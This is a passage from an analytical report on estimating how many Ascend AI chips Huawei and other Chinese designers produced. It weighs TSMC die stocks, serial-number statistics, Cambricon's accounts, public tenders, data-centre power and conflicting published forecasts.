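Estimates of how many dies Huawei obtained vary. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, counted nearly 3 million chips that matched Sophgo's design and probably went to Huawei, according to *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine*, a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. SemiAnalysis estimates 2.9 million. Government officials put the number at more than 2 million, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. The officials' figure is consistent with the other estimates,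 but if the true number was close to 2 million, Huawei had about 450,000 fewer pairs of dies for 910Cs than SemiAnalysis's estimate implies.

The price of the wafers gives a rough check on the figure of 2.9 million dies. Patel, Nishball and Xie write that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo. At an illustrative $10,000 each, that would pay for 50,000 wafers, or 4 million dies at 80 per wafer. About 73% of the dies would have to work to give 2.9 million, which is plausible for a process TSMC has run for years. At prices above about $13,800 per wafer, even a perfect yield would not give 2.9 million.

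The $500 million figure may not be independent, though. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, and that the rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions. Half of $1 billion is $500 million, and Patel, Nishball and Xie published their figure the same month. If they derived it from the possible penalty, it is closer to a minimum than an estimate.

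CSIS estimated that SMIC produced 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres, with about 16 fully working Ascend dies on each. At that rate, SMIC would have needed its whole 7-nanometre line for nine months to make these 2.9 million dies itself.

Huawei may also have still been getting TSMC wafers through another company, according to a rumour that Patel, Nishball and Xie mention but could not verify. TSMC responded to the 910C teardown by saying that the dies appeared to be the ones TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that it had since stopped making them. The matching design doesn't prove that TSMC had stopped, because dies made from the same masks a year apart would look almost identical. TSMC's production records would be better evidence.

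### How far the die bank went

Patel, Nishball and Xie calculate that 2.9 million dies are enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. This assumes that no packages fail. CSIS's industry sources said that only about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. If the same was true of the 910B, the dies would make 600,000 910Bs and about 790,000 910Cs.

That could still have covered everything Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. The table uses the shipment figures from Patel and colleagues and assumes that all the 2024 units were 910Bs.

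| Step | Dies |
|---|---|
| 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024, at one die each | 0.51 million |
| 152,000 910Bs shipped in 2025, at one each | 0.15 million |
| 653,000 910Cs shipped in 2025, at two each | 1.31 million |
| Total in shipped chips | 1.97 million |
| Total used, including failed packages | 2.62 million |
| Left from 2.9 million | 0.28 million |

Some of the 2024 units were 910Cs, so the remainder was probably smaller. It would have been larger if SMIC supplied some of the dies, as Patel and colleagues believe. In September 2025, they expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months.

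If TSMC's dies could have filled every Ascend shipped in those two years, the shipments are almost no help in estimating how many dies SMIC made. An analyst who calculated a yield by assuming that SMIC made all 805,000 chips from 2025 could get a number unrelated to SMIC's actual yield.

### Counting the same dies twice

A die bank can also make an analyst count one chip as two. The safe method is to keep a separate balance for dies:

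closing die bank = opening die bank + dies made or bought − dies used in packaging

A die leaves the bank when packaging starts, so the dies used in packaging include those in packages that fail. Adding the 1.85 million chips that TSMC's dies could make to the 1.31 million that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 gives 3.16 million, but this total counts dies twice, because many of the shipped chips, perhaps all of them, contain those same TSMC dies.

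Counting dies by date of manufacture can also put chips in the wrong year. TSMC says it stopped making these dies after October 2024, so they would all be counted in 2024 or earlier, but most of the 910Cs that used them shipped in 2025. SMIC's dies could also be counted a year early. The higher of Patel and colleagues' two forecasts for 2025 implies that SMIC would make about 2.5 million dies that year. The 430,000 910Cs in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate would need only about 1.1 million, including packaging losses, so Huawei could have made them all without any new wafers.

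A die bank is also easy to store, and inspectors who visited only data centres would miss it. If Huawei received all 2.9 million dies by October 2024 and drew on them for that year's shipments, it had about 2.2 million left at the end of December. If those dies were still on their wafers, they would fill about 1,500 standard 25-wafer boxes, which would fit in one storeroom.

### Which Ascends are Chinese chips?

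Huawei designed all of these chips, but "Chinese-made" could mean that the packaging, the logic dies or every major part came from China. Huawei shipped about 800,000 Ascends in 2025, but the number with both Chinese logic and Chinese memory may have been close to zero. A US official's figure of 200,000 for that year may exclude chips with foreign parts.

The share should be much higher in 2026. About two-thirds of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate probably combine SMIC's logic with Chinese memory.

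Limits on a country's total computing power would have to cover every Ascend chip, wherever its parts came from. A forecast of what China could build without imports should be based only on the chips whose logic and memory were both made in China. Using the 2025 total would count work done in Taiwan and South Korea as Chinese production.

### Serial numbers and German tanks

Analysts have occasionally estimated a factory's total output from a small number of its products. During the Second World War, Allied economists recorded the serial numbers on captured German tanks and their parts. If a factory numbers its products 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the captured ones are a random sample, a common estimate of the total is:

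N ≈ m + m/k − 1

N is the number produced, k is the number of products in the sample and m is the highest serial number among them. The formula adds an allowance to m for products with higher numbers. The sample is missing m − k numbers below m, spread over k gaps, so the average gap is m/k − 1. On average, the gap above m should be the same size.

If an analyst finds five chips numbered 212, 388, 541, 690 and 800, the estimate is 800 + 800/5 − 1, or 959. This estimate is very uncertain because, even if the factory had made 1,450 chips, there would be a 5% chance that all five were numbered 800 or lower. With 20 chips and the same highest number, the estimate falls to 839, and the total that would have that 5% chance falls to about 930. The precision depends mainly on the sample size, so a few dozen chips could give a good estimate even if the factory had made a million.

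The economists Richard Ruggles and Henry Brodie described the wartime work in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (1947). After the war, the Allies could compare their estimates of monthly tank production with German records.

| Month | Conventional intelligence | Serial numbers | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 1,000 | 169 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 1,550 | 244 | 271 |
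| August 1942 | 1,550 | 327 | 342 |

The first serial-number estimate was 39% too high, but the other two were within 10% of the records. Conventional intelligence estimates were four to eight times the recorded figures.

In practice, the work was more complicated than the formula, because analysts used serial numbers from gearboxes, engines and chassis and had to work out how each manufacturer assigned them. They also studied the marks that moulds had left on 64 wheels from two Panther tanks. They used the number of moulds, and British wheelmakers' advice on how many wheels each mould could produce, to estimate that Germany had made 270 Panthers in February 1944. The records showed 276.

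### Could the method count Ascends?

Epoch AI and Grunewald estimate Ascend output from memory, wafers and press reports, not serial numbers. The tank method, which estimates total output from the serial numbers in a sample, would be attractive because it doesn't depend on yields, but it needs consecutive numbers, a nearly random sample and knowledge of any gaps in the numbering.

Electronics companies often put a product code, a factory code and a date in a serial number, and restart the count for each batch. If Huawei made 50,000 chips a month and restarted the count every month, the highest number would stay near 50,000 even after it had made 600,000 chips in a year. An analyst who understood the format could estimate each batch separately, but would need far more chips. Huawei sold the 910B in at least four variants, according to Shan and Patel. If each of four variants had a separate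 count every month, there would be 48 batches in a year, and an analyst who wanted five chips from each would have to find 240 accelerators.

A random sample would be even harder to get. Laboratories buy the chips they can find, which may be early units or come from a single reseller. If they saw only chips from the first half of a production run, their estimate would be about half the true total. A large data centre wouldn't necessarily help, because it receives chips in batches, and a thousand accelerators with neighbouring numbers give little more information than one. The Allies captured tanks in many places, which probably mixed the numbers better.

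Huawei could also easily defeat the method by skipping blocks of numbers or assigning them at random. German manufacturers had little reason to expect anyone to use their serial numbers this way, but statisticians have been teaching the method for decades. Labels are easy to fake as well. CSIS quotes a report by The Information that smugglers copied serial numbers from Nvidia servers already in China and put them on other servers before inspections. The smugglers wanted to hide where the servers had gone, but copied numbers would also distort a production estimate.

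Date codes usually give the year and week when a package was finished. If 70 of 100 randomly chosen 910Cs had codes from 2025 and 30 from 2024, Huawei probably packaged more than twice as many in 2025 as in 2024. An analyst would still need one year's total to turn that ratio into a number of chips. The codes also wouldn't show when the logic dies were made, and the dies could have spent a year in the die bank before packaging.

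Serial numbers could still give a minimum count. If an analyst knew that Huawei had numbered a batch without gaps, and found chips from it numbered 3,000 and 41,000, the analyst could conclude that the batch contained at least 38,001 chips. The sample wouldn't need to be random.

### What a few samples can prove

One 910B was enough to prove that a TSMC-made die had reached Huawei despite the export controls, and one opened 950PR could show what kind of memory its design uses. Estimating how common a part is takes many more chips. If a share s of all Ascends contain SMIC dies, the chance that n randomly chosen chips all contain TSMC dies is:

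(1 − s)ⁿ

If an analyst examined two chips, SMIC's share, s, could be as high as 78% and there would still be a 5% chance of finding only TSMC dies. With ten chips, the limit is 26%, and lowering it to 5% would take about 60 chips. The two or more 910Cs that TechInsights opened are therefore compatible with SMIC having made most of the dies, even before allowing for the sample not being random.

To choose chips at random, an analyst needs a sampling frame, which is a list of all the chips that could be picked. With a data centre's inventory, the analyst could estimate the share of SMIC dies in that building, but not in the whole country. A national list, such as a register of chips under a treaty, would give the total directly if it were complete, and inspectors could check a random sample of its entries.

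## Evidence from company accounts, purchases and data centres

Nobody has published a register of China's AI chips, but annual reports, tender notices and announcements of new data centres contain some of the information it would hold. The best information comes from the chip designer Cambricon, which is listed in Shanghai and whose annual reports give the number of chips it makes and sells.

### Cambricon's published numbers

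Cambricon's *2025年年度报告* (2026), its annual report for 2025, states that the company produced 127,673 "chips and boards" that year and sold 117,436. These totals mix data-centre accelerators with edge chips, which are small, cheap processors for use outside data centres. Epoch AI separates the two with the growth rates and revenue that Cambricon publishes:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Units sold in 2024, from reported growth of 201.57% | 38,943 |
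| Units produced in 2024, from reported growth of 409.84% | 25,042 |
| Edge chips sold in 2024 (the difference) | 13,901 |
| Average edge price, from 6.54 million yuan of edge revenue | 471 yuan |
| Edge chips sold in 2025, from 3.39 million yuan of edge revenue | 7,204 |
| Siyuan 590 accelerators sold in 2025 (117,436 − 7,204) | 110,232 |

The third step, which is the weakest, assumes that Cambricon produced only Siyuan 590s, its main accelerator, in 2024 and sold them all that year. Outside estimates of 25,000 to 26,000 Siyuan 590s for 2024 support this, and an error would matter little for 2025. The estimate of 2025 sales is 103,000 accelerators if edge chips cost half as much as Epoch assumes and 114,000 if they cost twice as much.

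The price is a further check. Cambricon earned 6.48 billion yuan from data-centre products in 2025, or about 58,800 yuan ($8,500) for each Siyuan 590. In September 2025, press reports put the chip's market price at 60,000 to 80,000 yuan, and large buyers usually get discounts. Dividing the revenue by those reported prices gives 81,000 to 108,000 chips, which is up to 27% too low. This suggests roughly how accurate the method might be for a Chinese company that publishes its revenue but not how many chips it sells.

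Epoch also checked the 2024 figure against purchases by Cambricon's largest customer, which provided 79% of that year's revenue. Most observers think this customer was ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. According to separate reports, ByteDance bought about 20,000 Siyuan 590s, or 80% of Epoch's total.

The customer evidence for 2025 is more confusing. The largest customer accounted for only 26% of revenue, and Cambricon describes four of its top five customers as new. The other, its third-largest, is a long-standing partner whose purchases work out at 1.24 billion yuan, or 19% of revenue. If ByteDance buys directly, it is presumably this customer. Yet Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* attributes more than half of Cambricon's orders to ByteDance. Both figures could be right if ByteDance buys partly through server makers, or if the orders include chips for 2026.

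Cambricon held 857,057 chips and boards at the end of 2025, about seven times its annual sales. Most of them must be much cheaper than the Siyuan 590, because at that chip's average cost of 26,300 yuan they would be worth 22.5 billion yuan, and Cambricon values its entire inventory at 4.9 billion. Production exceeded sales by 10,237 units, but the stock grew by only about 5,400. The other 4,900 or so may have gone to testing, internal use or scrap.

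The accounts also give some indication of output in 2026. Inventory rose by 3.2 billion yuan in 2025, mostly because Cambricon bought more raw materials. At the same cost per chip, the increase would pay for about 120,000 more Siyuan 590s.

Cambricon's reported target for 2026 was much higher, at 500,000 accelerators. According to Tom's Hardware, at most 300,000 of these would be the Siyuan 590 and its successor, the 690. Epoch's table lists all 500,000 as those two models, which would overstate the planned number of these powerful chips by at least 200,000. The market researcher IDC puts Cambricon's share of Chinese accelerator shipments in the first half of 2026 at 5%, or about 100,000 chips. At that pace, Cambricon would ship about 200,000 over the year. *Cambricon Slides Even as Chinese AI Chipmaker's First-Half Earnings Double* (Zheng, 2026) reports that revenue more than doubled, which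 is consistent with IDC's estimate.

### Huawei's $12 billion

Huawei has no listed shares and reports results for the whole group, which also sells phones and telecom equipment. Group revenue grew by 2.2% in 2025, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei FY2025*. It could have grown by that much whether sales of Ascend AI chips doubled or stayed flat.

The available revenue figure comes from a leak. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips that year, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to Arámburo. RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026) gives a price of 50,000 to 70,000 yuan for the Ascend 950PR, which accounted for most of the orders.

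The table converts $12 billion into a number of chips, using an exchange rate of 6.9 yuan to the dollar. Two rows add the 20% price rise that Tom's Hardware reported after demand increased. Two rows assume that Huawei sells every chip inside a server at a 38% premium, which is one estimate of the premium for an eight-chip Nvidia H100 server.

| How Huawei sells the chips | At 50,000 yuan | At 70,000 yuan |
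|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 1.66 million | 1.18 million |
| Chips alone, after a 20% price rise | 1.38 million | 0.99 million |
| In servers | 1.20 million | 0.86 million |
| In servers, after a 20% price rise | 1.00 million | 0.71 million |

The same revenue could therefore mean between 0.7 million and 1.7 million chips. Even the lower figure may be too high if Huawei's premium is larger than 38%. Its biggest systems include a lot of optical networking, and it is unclear whether the $12 billion includes that equipment. Some of the revenue will also come from other Ascend models sold at different prices.

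The leaked figures are consistent with one another. If most of the orders were for the 950PR, those orders were worth more than $6 billion. That is at least $8,000 (about 55,000 yuan) per chip for the reported target of 750,000 units, which is within RTHK's range. But all three figures come from anonymous sources, who could be the same people.

Another approach uses the previous year's average price. Dividing $7.5 billion by the 805,000 Ascends that SemiAnalysis estimated for 2025 gives about $9,300 per chip, and at that price $12 billion would buy 1.29 million. Any error in SemiAnalysis's count would also affect this result, so the result can't be used to confirm the count.

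The $12 billion was also an expectation based on orders. Because supply was short of demand, some of the chips ordered may be made and counted as revenue only in 2027.

Huawei's own use of Ascends causes the opposite error, making its sales understate its output. When Huawei installs the chips in its cloud data centres, it makes no sale to an outside customer, and group accounts cancel out sales between divisions. If Huawei kept a fifth of its chips, its output would be 25% higher than its sales. Cambricon's accounts have no comparable gap, because it sells nearly all of its chips to other companies.

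### Chips from other Chinese designers

A count of Huawei's chips alone misses about half of the accelerators that Chinese companies have designed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the main designers' sales to date:

| Designer | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 701,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
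| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Enflame, Iluvatar, Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren | 195,000 | 36,700 |

The other nine designers account for 49% of the chips but only 23% of the computing power, because most of their chips are much weaker than the Ascend 910C. Omitting them is therefore a serious problem for an inspector who has to find every chip, but a smaller one for an analyst estimating how much AI China can train. Some of these chips also came from foreign factories, so the table overstates what China made at home.

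The totals don't all cover the same period. Iluvatar's, for example, stops at June 2025. Cambricon's is about 35,000 higher than Epoch's figures for 2024 and 2025 combined, and the extra chips may be older models or sales from early 2026.

IDC's shipment figures for the first half of 2026 point to a similar split. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators, or 28% of the Chinese market, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of a Reuters report. T-Head had 7%, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) puts total shipments at about 2 million, so those four shipped about 380,000 between them. Nvidia had 34%, which leaves 19% for suppliers not named in the report. Huawei therefore shipped between 42% and 60% of the Chinese-designed chips, depending on how much of that 19% came from Chinese suppliers.

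However, IDC's Nvidia figure raises doubts about the survey. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) puts Nvidia ahead of Huawei, with 678,000 accelerators making up its 34% share. But Nvidia's chief executive said earlier in the year that its share of the Chinese market was zero, and Huawei's Eric Xu has claimed that Ascend outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). IDC did not say which products it included. It may have counted weaker cards, or chips that reached China through other companies. IDC's Huawei figure also deserves some caution until IDC explains how it counted Nvidia's chips.

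The quality of the evidence varies widely between these companies. T-Head and Kunlunxin belong to Alibaba and Baidu, which run many of the chips in their own data centres, so counting their chips presents the same problem as counting Huawei's. Hygon publishes accounts, and its directors accept legal liability for the contents of *2026年半年度报告摘要* (2026), a summary of its half-year report, although no auditor has checked it. But Hygon also sells ordinary server processors, and an analyst would first have to separate those sales from its AI chip sales.

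Moore Threads reported revenue of 1.736 billion yuan for the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). At Cambricon's average price, that would equal sales of about 30,000 accelerators. The real number could be higher if Moore Threads' chips are cheaper than Cambricon's, or lower because Moore Threads also sells graphics cards for personal computers.

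Companies that want to list their shares have to answer detailed questions. The Shanghai exchange sent Enflame a set of questions in February 2026. Enflame's reply to the exchange (2026), which begins with the company's products and competitors, came two months later, after its bank, lawyers and accountants had worked through the answers. For a small chip designer, such a reply may be the first public account of what it sells.

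### Public tenders

Chinese universities, government agencies and state-owned companies publish notices when they invite bids and award contracts. A detailed award notice lists the buyer, supplier, price, chip model and quantity, but many notices give only a total price or an amount of computing power.

C4ADS (2026), an American research group that traces illicit trade, used such records to look for restricted Nvidia chips. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each, which is a believable price for an H100. The chips were part of contracts worth millions of dollars, so searching only the contract titles would probably have missed them.

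The study also shows how little such a search can cover. ChinaTalk's median estimate is that smugglers brought 312,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025. Even if every chip was an Nvidia B200, worth about 2.5 H100s, smugglers brought in more than 60,000 chips in half a year, and C4ADS found less than 0.1% of them. It counted only chips named in the documents, and the buyers had good reason to avoid naming them. Buyers of Ascends don't have that reason, so tenders should cover a larger share of those chips. But Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, all reported to be major Ascend customers, are private companies that don't have to buy through public tenders.

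Because Cambricon's sales are known, they can be used to estimate what share of chips sold appears in tenders. For instance, if a search of 2025 tenders found 5,500 Siyuan 590s, it would have covered 5% of those sold. An analyst could then estimate Huawei's sales by multiplying the number of Ascends in the same tenders by 20, but only if Huawei's customers were as likely to publish tenders as Cambricon's. That is doubtful, because five customers provided 89% of Cambricon's revenue.

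Another way is to compare two lists, as biologists do when they mark fish, release them and see how many they catch again:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

N is the total number of clusters (groups of accelerators that work as one system), n₁ and n₂ are the numbers on each list, and m is the number on both. If 60 Ascend clusters appear in tenders, 50 in company announcements and 20 in both, the estimate is 150. The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a cluster more likely to be on the other. Large state projects probably appear on both, while private ones may appear on neither, so the true number would be higher.

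Announcements can also lead to counting chips that don't exist. RTHK reported in March that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order the 950PR, but a plan still has to become an order and then a delivery. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* describes the Atlas 960 SuperCluster, a system Huawei plans for 2027 with almost a million Ascend chips. That number is the most the design allows. Counting those chips as already made would add about three-quarters as many as Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 together.

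The same chips can also appear in several records. Suppose a city announces a cluster of 10,000 Ascends, a telecom company awards a contract for the first 4,000, and a university rents 1,000 of those. The three genuine records add up to 15,000 chips, although only 4,000 exist. To avoid this, an analyst has to match records by site, supplier and date, and count only hardware the buyer has accepted.

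### Counting at the data centre

Data centres are hard to hide, and their electricity supply limits how many chips they can run:

maximum chips = site power ÷ overhead for cooling ÷ power per installed chip

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910Cs, uses nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system, according to Tom's Hardware. If the Nvidia system draws 140 kilowatts for its 72 B200s, an illustrative figure, Huawei's draws about 550. That is about 1.4 kilowatts per Ascend and 1.9 per B200. If cooling adds 20%, a 100-megawatt site could run about 58,000 Ascends or 43,000 B200s.

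The two chip counts are fairly close, but the Ascends would have the computing power of about 47,000 H100s and the Nvidia chips that of 107,000. Mistaking one type of chip for the other would therefore cause a larger error than misjudging the power supply by half.

Floor area is a worse guide, because a hall can have room for more chips than its site can power. A CloudMatrix 384 fills 16 racks, so at 3 square metres per rack, including the aisles, a hall of 10,000 square metres could hold 80,000 Ascend chips. They would need about 115 megawatts before cooling. If the site had only 50 megawatts in all, it could run 29,000 chips, and the estimate from floor area would be almost three times too high.

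Estimates of the number of chips in a data centre can vary widely even when the site is well documented. For an Amazon data centre in Madison, Mississippi, Epoch AI estimated 320,000 Trainium2 chips, with a 90% interval of 190,000 to 540,000. The range was narrower at another Amazon site because the company had published figures for it. Epoch also knew which chips Amazon was installing, whereas an analyst studying a Chinese site may not know which company's chips are inside.

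Satellite images can't show whether a data centre uses Ascend or Nvidia chips, because servers with either can use the same kinds of substations, generators and cooling towers. Official policy is only weak evidence. Beijing has told Chinese companies to keep Nvidia hardware mainly for their overseas operations, according to Tom's Hardware, but IDC still counted hundreds of thousands of Nvidia accelerators entering the Chinese market in the first half of 2026. The images are more useful when a tender or an operator's statement names the chip, because they can then show whether the building exists and has enough power for the number announced.

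National figures could in principle set an upper limit on the combined computing power of all these sites. iiMedia Research, a Chinese market researcher, puts the country's AI computing power at 1,590 exaflops (billion billion operations a second) in 2025, up from 725 in 2024. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a government speech that gave the same total, so both figures probably come from the same source.

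If the official total refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, which is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for all the chips inside China. If it refers to 8-bit operations, it equals only 0.8 million. On the 16-bit reading, the increase in 2025 would equal 1.1 million Ascend 910Cs if China had installed nothing else. China also installed many Nvidia chips, so this upper limit is too high to help much in counting Ascends. The official total may also leave out smuggled chips or include equipment that nobody has switched on.

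### If companies stopped publishing

The Chinese government could remove much of this evidence. SMIC has already stopped reporting revenue by process, and Cambricon reports how much its largest customers paid and its largest suppliers received, but not their names. If Cambricon also withheld its unit figures, analysts could still estimate them by dividing revenue by price. If it withheld revenue from accelerators too, its chips would become almost as hard to count as Huawei's. Public buyers could describe chips in general terms in their tenders instead of naming the models, or stop publishing the notices.

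So far, the stock market has given companies a reason to disclose more. ChinaTalk expects more Chinese chip designers to go public and their prospectuses to include more about revenue and shipments. A government that wanted to hide production would have to exempt these companies from some disclosures or keep them off the exchange, which would make it harder for them to raise money.

Without new accounts, old reports would soon become less useful for estimating current sales. Cambricon's sales of about 135,000 Siyuan 590s in 2024 and 2025 would still be known, but an analyst estimating its 2026 sales would have to choose between the 200,000 implied by IDC's half-year figure and the reported target of 500,000. The difference is more than twice Cambricon's total sales in the previous two years.

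## How the published totals compare

Published figures for Huawei's 2025 Ascend output range from 200,000 to 812,000. The analysts and officials behind them disagree about some facts, but they also counted different things. Some counted the chips Huawei shipped, some counted the chips it could make, and some counted dies. Several published their figures before the year ended.

Only SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI explain in any detail how they reached their totals. Epoch AI also relays estimates from Bernstein, a Wall Street research firm, from the Financial Times and from the Chinese news site 36kr, all of which appeared in the press without an explanation of how they were made. Bloomberg's figures come from unnamed people familiar with Huawei's plans, and Gulf News republished its article in full as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. IDC counted shipments after the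 year had ended, in a report seen by Reuters and summarised in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. For 2026, DIGITIMES also gives a forecast in *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy*, and McGuire gives two scenarios in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper that argues for export controls.

| Year | Source and date | Figure | What was counted | Method |
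|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 507,000 | Ascends shipped | Supply-chain model |
| 2024 | Bernstein, via Epoch AI | 450,000 | 910Bs only | Unpublished |
| 2024 | 36kr, via Epoch AI | 400,000 | 910Bs shipped | Press report |
| 2024 | Financial Times, via Epoch AI | 200,000 | 910Bs only | Press report |
| 2024 | Epoch AI, 2026 | 450,000 | 400,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs | Blend of the figures above |
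| 2025 | US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 at most | Ascend production capacity | Unpublished |
| 2025 | Bloomberg, 2025 | 300,000 | 910Cs only | Anonymous sources |
| 2025 | McGuire, December 2025 | 400,000 (high case 800,000) | 910Cs | Scenarios |
| 2025 | Bernstein, via Epoch AI | 700,000 | 910Bs and 910Cs, half each | Unpublished |
| 2025 | Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | Ascends produced | Blend, mostly SemiAnalysis |
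| 2025 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | Ascends shipped | Model, partly a forecast |
| 2025 | IDC, 2026 | 812,000 | Cards shipped in China | Market survey |
| 2026 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs with Chinese HBM | Memory forecast |
| 2026 | Bloomberg, 2025 | 1.6 million dies at most | Dies, including those for 600,000 910Cs | Anonymous sources |
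| 2026 | White House officials, December 2025 | "A few million" | 910C production capacity | Unpublished |
| 2026 | McGuire, December 2025 | 1 million (high case 2 million) | 910Cs and 950s | Scenarios |
| 2026 | DIGITIMES, April 2026 | Over 1.06 million | Half of all high-end Chinese accelerators | Forecast |
| 2026 | Wall Street Journal, via Epoch AI | 1.5 million | Ascends Huawei expected to ship | Press report |
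| 2026 | Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million | Ascends of all models | Model of memory supply |
| First half of 2026 | IDC, 2026 | 572,000 | Accelerators shipped in China | Market survey |

### The Commerce Department's 200,000

On 12 June 2025 a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls at the Commerce Department, whether Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's recent figure of 200,000 Chinese AI chips covered only Huawei or every Chinese company. Kessler replied that Huawei's capacity to produce Ascend chips in 2025 would be "at or below 200,000", according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. He added that the United States should not have a false sense of security, because China was catching up quickly (Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025)).

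Epoch AI suggests that the figure may cover only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. That would explain why the figure is so low, but this is Epoch's guess, and Kessler's reported answer did not mention where the parts came from. The closest support is a letter to Lutnick that August in which John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), described the 200,000 as the number Huawei could "indigenously manufacture". "Indigenously" may reflect what the department meant, or it may be Moolenaar's paraphrase.

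Taken literally, Epoch's reading means that Chinese factories supplied the 1.6 million HBM stacks needed for 200,000 910Cs, but they made very little HBM in 2025. The 200,000 figure makes more sense as a count of chips with logic dies from SMIC and memory from any supplier. Huawei could then have shipped 800,000 Ascends in total that year, because it had enough TSMC dies in stock to make the rest.

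Patel and colleagues reject the department's figure of 200,000 as "significantly off the mark". They argue that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity. This objection concerns Chinese-made dies, so it would apply even if the department had left out chips with TSMC dies. CSIS's much lower estimate of capacity also supports the objection, because it implies that SMIC could have made the 400,000 dies for 200,000 910Cs with about a tenth of its 7-nanometre line.

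Both arguments concern what SMIC could make. Patel and colleagues also forecast that SMIC would actually make enough dies for well over a million Ascends in 2025, but it may have made far fewer because Huawei had TSMC's dies to use up. A low figure for actual output would therefore be easy to believe. Kessler's figure is harder to defend because it is for capacity.

### Dies, packages and misquoted figures

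Bloomberg's 300,000 for 2025 covers only the 910C, so it doesn't conflict with the totals near 800,000. A forum post by DanX in *invezz news on Huawei*, which copies a summary of the same plans, says that Huawei expected to supply about 1 million dies across all models that year. The 910Cs would use 600,000 of them, at two each. If the other 400,000 went into single-die 910Bs, Huawei would have 700,000 packages, which matches Bernstein's total and is 13% below SemiAnalysis's. The source is weak, and the post says that its numbers include stock, some of which Huawei may not have packaged that year.

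The plan for 2026 is easier to misread because its total of 1.6 million counts dies, and Huawei would finish only 800,000 to 1 million packages from them. The planned 600,000 910Cs would take 1.2 million dies, and the remaining 400,000 are enough for 200,000 two-die Ascend 950s or 400,000 910Bs. The plan therefore doesn't confirm the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI and the Wall Street Journal expected. The summary that DanX copied calls the 1.6 million "chips" in its first line and "dies" further down, so anyone who read only the first line would overstate the plan by 60% to 100%.

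Figures also change as authors cite one another. McGuire writes that SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips in 2025 because of the HBM shortage. The September SemiAnalysis article by Patel and colleagues gives 805,000 for that year, and its closest match to McGuire's range is its forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026. McGuire also describes 800,000 chips in 2025 as double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published its estimate of 805,000 three months earlier.

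### Forecasts and later counts

IDC's survey is the only count in the table that covers all of 2025 and was made after the year ended. Its total of 812,000 is within 1% of SemiAnalysis's estimate, which Patel and colleagues published almost four months before the end of the year. Bernstein's estimate was 14% below IDC's total. The Commerce Department's ceiling was a quarter of IDC's total, and the case that McGuire called very aggressive was close to it.

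The survey is hard to check. IDC credits Cambricon with 116,000 cards in 2025, close to the figure of about 110,000 accelerators that the company's annual report implies. But IDC could have taken its number from that report, and Huawei publishes nothing similar.

IDC's Nvidia figure fits less well with other evidence. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* reports that Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million cards in China in 2025. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s between February 2024 and April 2025, when the US government stopped the sales. Smuggled chips would account for only part of the difference, so IDC probably included weaker cards. If it also counted weaker Huawei cards, some of the 812,000 are not 910Bs or 910Cs.

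DIGITIMES's forecast also suggests that the totals depend on how each source defines the chips it counts. DIGITIMES expects Chinese companies to ship 2.123 million "high-end" accelerators in 2026, up 136%, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese cards in 2025.

Huawei's 572,000 shipments in the first half of 2026 are already about twice SemiAnalysis's forecast for the full year. At the same pace, Huawei would ship 1.14 million in 2026, a little more than DIGITIMES's minimum and McGuire's middle scenario. To reach 1.5 million, it would need to ship 928,000 in the second half, 62% more than in the first. Growing output makes that possible, but delays in Chinese HBM make it less likely. Huawei's claim that Ascend outsells Nvidia in China does little to settle the total, because the version that ServerNews reports is a ranking without a unit count. Huawei also conceded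 that statistics on Nvidia's share are hard to collect.

### From 300,000 chips to 1.5 million

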